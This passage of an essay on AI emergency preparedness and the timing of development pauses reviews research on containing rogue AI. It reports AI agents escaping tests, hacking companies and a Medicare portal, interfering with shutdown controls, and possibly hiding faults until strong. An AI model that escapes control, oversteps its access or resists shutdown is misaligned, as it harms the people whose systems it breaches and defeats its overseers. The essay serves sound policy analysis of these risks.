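Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued that the US government should prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism and pandemics, whose form and timing it also can't predict exactly. In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found gaps at every stage of a response. Governments and developers have no agreed list of warning signs, and they rely mostly on developers' own tests, which few outsiders check. Developers' safety frameworks don't clearly define when an incident becomes an emergency. Ordinary security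 tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

RAND recommended shared criteria for detecting a loss of control, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and fast, flexible containment measures. The Hugging Face attack a year later fits RAND's diagnosis fairly well, especially on detection.

Gruetzemacher separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control. In an accident, a group of AI systems might, for example, compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers that would stop such systems automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Against an AI that adapts to what people do, the paper recommends a planned series of stronger measures that officials authorise one at a time. Officials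 would also have to remove the threat before restoring services, because a surviving copy of the AI could start the incident again.

The weak point is diagnosis, because responders have to know which kind of incident they face, possibly within hours, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. Circuit-breakers could act before anyone knew what kind of incident it was, but they can also go off by mistake, so they make most sense where a short stoppage does little harm.

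If the AI has already spread around the world, the options are much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

| Option | Likely cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Massive damage to power and communications, and perhaps nuclear war if other countries mistake it for an attack | Buildings may shield the computers |
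| Shutting down the internet | Severe disruption of essential services | The network has many alternative routes, and the AI would survive on machines already running it |
| Specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power | The tools might themselves escape control | Nobody has shown that they would work, and limits that keep them safe might make them too weak |

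Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing this situation is most important. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so the pessimistic conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread everywhere. It is a good reason to act while local measures are still enough.

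### When copies run in several countries

Suppose a system is running in ten countries and each has an independent 90 percent chance of shutting down its copies in time. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35 percent. If planning together raised each country's chance to 99 percent, the total would be 90 percent. One country that refuses, perhaps because it suspects a trick or can't afford the stoppage, could leave the others with a system that keeps coming back.

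Countries may not agree on what is happening. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior officials advising the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Retaliating against China, for example, would destroy the cooperation that stopping a rogue AI might require. Participants wanted faster ways to identify an attacker, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan before the crisis.

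An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month after discovering the break-in to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Australia is an American ally, and the portal held statistics. The same delay could be much more dangerous if an American AI broke into a Chinese military network.

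Somebody also has to decide whether an incident is an international emergency, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out. Chatham House suggests using existing organisations. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for incidents that cross borders. These organisations could act without a new treaty, but they couldn't order a country to turn off its data centres.

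*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That gives Beijing a reason to want warnings from abroad. The incident notifications that China and the United States have agreed to discuss could provide them.

### Who has to report an incident?

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI system has broken out, according to Fischer and Presta. California's law sets reporting deadlines only for a narrow class of "critical safety incidents", and no breakout so far has clearly qualified. The laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027 use essentially the same definition.

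The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because it caused no deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents under the Commission's guidance, but the guidance isn't binding.

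Rules that apply only after serious harm are badly suited to misaligned AI. Other developers need to hear about an AI that escapes even if it causes no serious harm, since their own systems may have the same fault.

When companies have no clear duty to report incidents, they decide for themselves what to disclose. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it. OpenAI has been more open about the Hugging Face incident. It gave METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, although it asked them to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July. METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root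 cause investigations*.

Public counts of incidents involving AI agents are of little use so far. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) cites a database in Vienna that lists 30 such incidents since 2022, including some in which agents interfered with shutdown controls. But OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

The proposed jail terms could make matters worse if they gave developers a reason to hide incidents. Reserving the harshest penalties for concealment would be better. International channels are even weaker, because alerts under the Paris Call are voluntary and don't involve the American or Chinese government.

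### Would a small disaster prevent a large one?

Some people hope that a frightening but survivable accident will persuade governments to restrain AI before a catastrophe. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" against making AI systems any smarter. This hope has some basis, because people often accept burdensome rules only after something has gone wrong.

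Suppose that small accidents are nine times as frequent as catastrophes, and that each has a 30 percent chance of prompting enough restraint to prevent a catastrophe. If people consider each accident afresh, the chance that restraint comes in time is

(9 × 0.3) / (9 × 0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.73

or 73 percent. If people who shrug off the first accident shrug off all the others too, it is only 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the results shows how much depends on whether people keep learning or get used to accidents.

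Both figures assume that dangerous systems give some warning. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would give none. If there is a 50 percent chance that the dangerous systems are like this, the figures fall to 36 and 14 percent. Small accidents could even mislead developers, who may correct every fault they can see and become confident in a system that is hiding others.

People may also disagree about what an accident means. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its test, so some critics found the result unsurprising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the same abilities help defenders, and that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures the important issues. Stix and colleagues worry that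 calling every malfunction a loss of control could make people sceptical of real cases.

Cappelen and colleagues expected a ban only after a large accident with no simple remedy. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, and better monitoring and isolation might have stopped it. By their reasoning, it should have led to repairs rather than a ban, and it mostly did. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked companies during tests, paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent escape attempts.

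In September the companies were more cautious about releases. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Google withheld its most powerful model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The companies gave something up by restricting release, but these decisions did not restrict further development.

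Governments did less. Some American politicians called for mandatory rules, but the White House Accord that followed has no penalties. A committee of the British Parliament asked for an independent AI regulator, but the International Bar Association links that request to deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data. The July attack also can't explain Anthropic's call for an option to slow down, because that call came in June. The incidents probably strengthened demands that people were already making.

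A larger accident might have more effect, but nobody can count on one that is large enough to change minds but small enough to survive. Small accidents could have more effect if governments decided beforehand how to respond to them. For example, a law could require any company whose system copies itself to outside computers to stop training more capable models until independent investigators have found the cause. Legislators might accept such a law more readily before they know which company it will affect.

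## When does restraint raise the risk?

A law that made a company stop training after one of its systems escaped would leave the company's other systems running. If those systems are the main danger, the halt prolongs the danger unless somebody uses the time to make them safer.

### When delay adds exposure

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when a pause is worth its own danger. The scenario is the same as for the competing laboratories, with an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard of the system already in use. If development then resumes at its old pace, a short pause lowers the total risk only when

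m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

At the start of the takeoff, m × A is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and w is only 0.002, so pausing clearly reduces the risk. By month 15.9, A has fallen to about 0.93 and w has risen to about 0.08, so m × A equals w. A pause after that adds to the risk because the system already in use is so dangerous. The date shifts a little with what the laboratory does in the meantime. Pausing reduces the risk until month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its research computing into safety work, but only until month 14.8 if it uses everything to serve customers.

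If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and every such pause adds risk, as does a slower pace. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would then stretch the takeoff to 30 months and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so this possibility is hard to dismiss. But it is a weak argument for full speed, which still ends in catastrophe three times out of four.

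### Getting through the danger faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and rises for a while before falling as people invent better protection. Moving through the dangerous stretch twice as fast then halves the cumulative hazard, because the world spends half as long at each level of technology. If progress stops partway through, the same risk recurs every year forever, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies will pay more for safety, so growth also leads people to take serious precautions sooner.

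The effect may be small. In the paper's worked example, a jump ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent. Still, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

The answer changes if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power z. Doubling the speed then multiplies the cumulative hazard by

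2^(z − 1)

so the total halves if z is 0, stays the same if z is 1, and doubles if z is 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous for this kind of risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also requires everything to speed up together. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and only the dangerous technology accelerates, which turns an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one. A race to build more capable AI looks more like that example than like general economic growth. They say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technology, and that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

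### The lives lost by waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a different harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises their life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

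(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

A 97 percent risk would still be a terrible one to take if waiting could reduce it. In Bostrom's fuller model, safety improves over time while people keep dying of other causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile, approximately, when

fall in risk over the year > d × (1 − current risk)

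where d is the yearly chance of dying from something else. With d at 2.5 percent and a current risk of 20 percent, the risk has to fall by more than 2 percentage points a year.

Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years. It is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk.

Much depends on d, the yearly risk of loss while waiting. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by dividing one by the 40 years people have left to live. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He also objects to leaving out future generations. For civilisation as a whole, the relevant risk is an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, which he puts at roughly 0.1 percent a year.

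The table applies the rule above to an invented case in which the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year.

| What counts as a loss while waiting | Yearly chance | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
| Deaths of people alive today, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 19 years | 7% |
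| Loss of civilisation's future | 0.1% | 38 years | 1% |

The same facts about AI can therefore justify waiting nine years or nearly forty. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

Other choices matter less. Giving less weight to the distant future generally lengthens the wait, because most of those 1,400 years are far off. Expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens the wait.

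The last column implies that people who care mostly about their own survival should accept a much larger risk than humanity as a whole should. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, reached the same conclusion and warned that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, if a selfish developer would accept a 19 percent risk, a technique that lowered the risk from 30 percent to 19 percent could lead it to launch.

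Carlsmith thinks delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects that to be quite easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. But he criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. Once delay reduces the risk from AI by less than other dangers add, waiting longer raises the total risk. Those other dangers could also grow during a pause, for example if existing AI systems made biological weapons easier to build.

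Bostrom and Gan seem to disagree about when to pause. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, whereas Gan finds that a pause near the end of the takeoff adds risk. They differ largely because Gan's model assumes the laboratory keeps using the finished system during the pause. If the laboratory locked the system away instead, w would fall and a late pause could be worthwhile again. At month 15.9, for example, if restrictions halved w, a pause would remove twice as much risk as it added. A late pause therefore makes sense only with strict limits on internal deployment.

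### When one country slows down alone

The most striking examples of restraint raising the risk come from Gan's model of two countries, in which the follower starts six months behind and races regardless of what the leader does. The table shows the chance that the first catastrophe comes from each country. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | From the leader | From the follower | World total |
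|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety, to a share of 25% | 41% | 16% | 57% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |

Without a follower, a monthly cap would lower the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and a rule requiring older models would lower it to 68 percent. When a follower is racing, either rule makes the world less safe than no rule.

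A cap on monthly risk can raise the risk of catastrophe because it has no effect until the danger approaches the limit, which happens late in the takeoff. The leader then slows down with very dangerous systems already in use. The follower closes much of the gap by copying, and soon has equally dangerous systems but less safety knowledge. In the model, the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, so a leader that takes longer to finish also leaves the world exposed to the follower for longer.

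Limits on the share of compute spread the delay over the whole takeoff, including the early part when systems are less dangerous. A pause at the start works better still, because the follower then catches up to a fairly safe level. Moving compute from customers to safety doesn't slow the leader, so it gives the follower no extra time.

If the leader pauses for 12 months, the follower catches up and the leader has no time left to respond to anything unexpected. The common rule that worked best without a foreign rival would be much too slow here, because the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. Without extra safety work, the best fixed research share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent of compute, which still leaves a world risk of 57 percent.

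All these results assume that the first country to finish makes the other one safe, perhaps by intervening. If each country remains dangerous until it has completed its own takeoff, the world risk is 99 percent in a race and 94 percent even if the leader pauses. The leader can then reduce the risk more by giving away its safety research. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with a pause would fall from 94 percent to 47 percent. A government that wants to slow its own companies should therefore act early and publish what they learn about safety, though it would have to separate those findings from ones that help the rival advance.

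### Who would enforce the limits?

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that enforcing it could concentrate power. He is less worried about national regulators, because a regulator doesn't have to build what it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without making any, while companies still compete to build them.

Rival states have no obviously neutral party to judge whether their AI systems are safe. An international body would need to see how an American system worked, and Washington would assume that anything Chinese inspectors saw would reach Beijing. States could avoid this problem by merging their efforts into one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else. Either outcome would leave very few people in charge of an extremely powerful technology.

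Better algorithms would also help secret projects to catch up. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, as in an estimate that Carlsmith cites, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader after

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Slower research during a pause might lengthen these times. But inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much scarier than controls on computing. He thinks limits on compute could work for at least a few years, but doubts that they could hold for decades.

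Restraint might also help authoritarian states. Democracies could lose their lead by regulating when others don't, or by sharing secrets so that everybody can check a system's safety. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Some of them assume that permanent dictatorship could never be nearly as bad as extinction, or that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. He isn't convinced that either assumption justifies ignoring the problem.

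Badly designed limits could also provoke a backlash. If a government stopped AI development for a year at great cost and without any visible benefit, voters would probably be less willing to accept a second, better-timed pause.

Unrestrained development can concentrate power as well, in a company or in the government that wins a race. Restraint could give societies more time to prepare for that. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their powers expire unless states renew them, and requiring the bodies to be open about their work. These safeguards seem worth having, but a country with overwhelming military superiority could ignore them.

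Despite these worries, Carlsmith favours "building the brakes", an idea close to MIRI's off switch. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic futures only by slowing down, then people who reject restraint are in effect planning to die in those futures. Even a few extra years could be valuable, because the first years of additional safety research would probably achieve the most.

He prefers checks at each new level of capability, with a real way to pass them, over one long stop, and he wants alignment research on actual AI systems to continue throughout. He would also be willing to ease restraint while some risk remained, if the downsides of holding back had become too great. His position is quite different from MIRI's open-ended halt.

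### Progress stored up during a pause

Chip factories would keep running while AI laboratories paused, so a long pause could end with a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Carlsmith calls this stored-up progress an *overhang* and worries that it would harm a society that hadn't adapted to it.

In Gan's single-laboratory model, a compute overhang can reduce the risk. After a one-year pause, the laboratory has four times as much compute, which doubles the speed of its research, so it spends fewer months at each dangerous level. A pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything about safety. If the pause began after month 12.8, the added months with a dangerous system would outweigh this gain.

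This result assumes that monthly risk rises only in proportion to the speed of AI development. If moving twice as fast more than doubles the monthly risk, perhaps because safety teams can't test each new system before the next one arrives, the catch-up could add risk instead.

A rule for how development restarts would reduce the problem. After a year's pause, a laboratory could repeat its original pace by using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The rest could go to serving customers or to safety work. But such a rule would have to bind every competitor. If a pause ended because an agreement had collapsed, each side would probably use all its compute for capability research.

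### The case for racing

Some people conclude from this that a country should try to win the race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, wrote that year that the free world's survival would be at stake.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing to build AGI in detail before rejecting it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security therefore depends on who wins, and that others are already racing or soon will be. Supporters can add that safe AGI would bring enormous benefits, which are better sooner than later. They can also argue that a small lead could become decisive once AI systems improve themselves, and that researchers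 need the most advanced systems to learn how to align them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with a game in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

They first reply that these payoffs leave out too much danger. A race could lead to a takeover by misaligned AI, a war started by a country that expects to lose the race, or a winner that uses its AI for tyranny. Rapid change could also cause institutions to collapse, or people could gradually hand over control of their societies to AI. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

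If racing alone carried a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe worth 0, its expected value would fall from 4 to 2.8, and the game would become a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against a rival that was certain to race. But they don't think any rival is certain to race, and they note that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to do so. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, because they expect it to bring most of the same benefits with much less danger. Their argument is persuasive as long as a country can still influence its rival.

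The claim that alignment research needs advanced systems could be true even if nobody cared about winning. Gan tests a version of it in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. Under these assumptions, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the start of the takeoff to month 9.2. Pausing at that point leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately and 75 percent for not pausing. The claim may therefore justify a later pause, but in this model it falls far short of justifying a race.

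### Wars between smaller powers

The argument about racing usually concerns the United States and China, but a small country at war may be even less willing to slow down for safety. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't directly between great powers. In 2024, there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

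Such wars could make loss of control more likely. An army short of time and soldiers might deploy a poorly aligned system because a safer one was slower or less capable. A government that had lost many of its officials might let AI take over intelligence work, coordination and decisions, which would give a misaligned system more information and authority. With many AI systems and people interacting in the confusion of a war, it could also be hard to see that a system was out of control, work out whose it was, or stop it.

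Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their hypotheses and don't try to estimate its probability. It depends on smaller powers getting AI capable enough to be dangerous, and the three researchers don't predict when that might happen. Armies want weapons that behave predictably, so they might reject a badly aligned system even under pressure. Governments could use AI to assist their officials instead of replacing them, and AI might make monitoring easier. The researchers consider the question a priority for further work.

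If they are right, restraint by careful suppliers could sometimes raise the risk. A government at war that couldn't buy a closely monitored model from an American company might download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A less controllable system would then be used in the war instead of the company's. Selling to every army would be a poor solution, since it would put more AI into more wars. Limits on sales would work better if open-weight models were also restricted.
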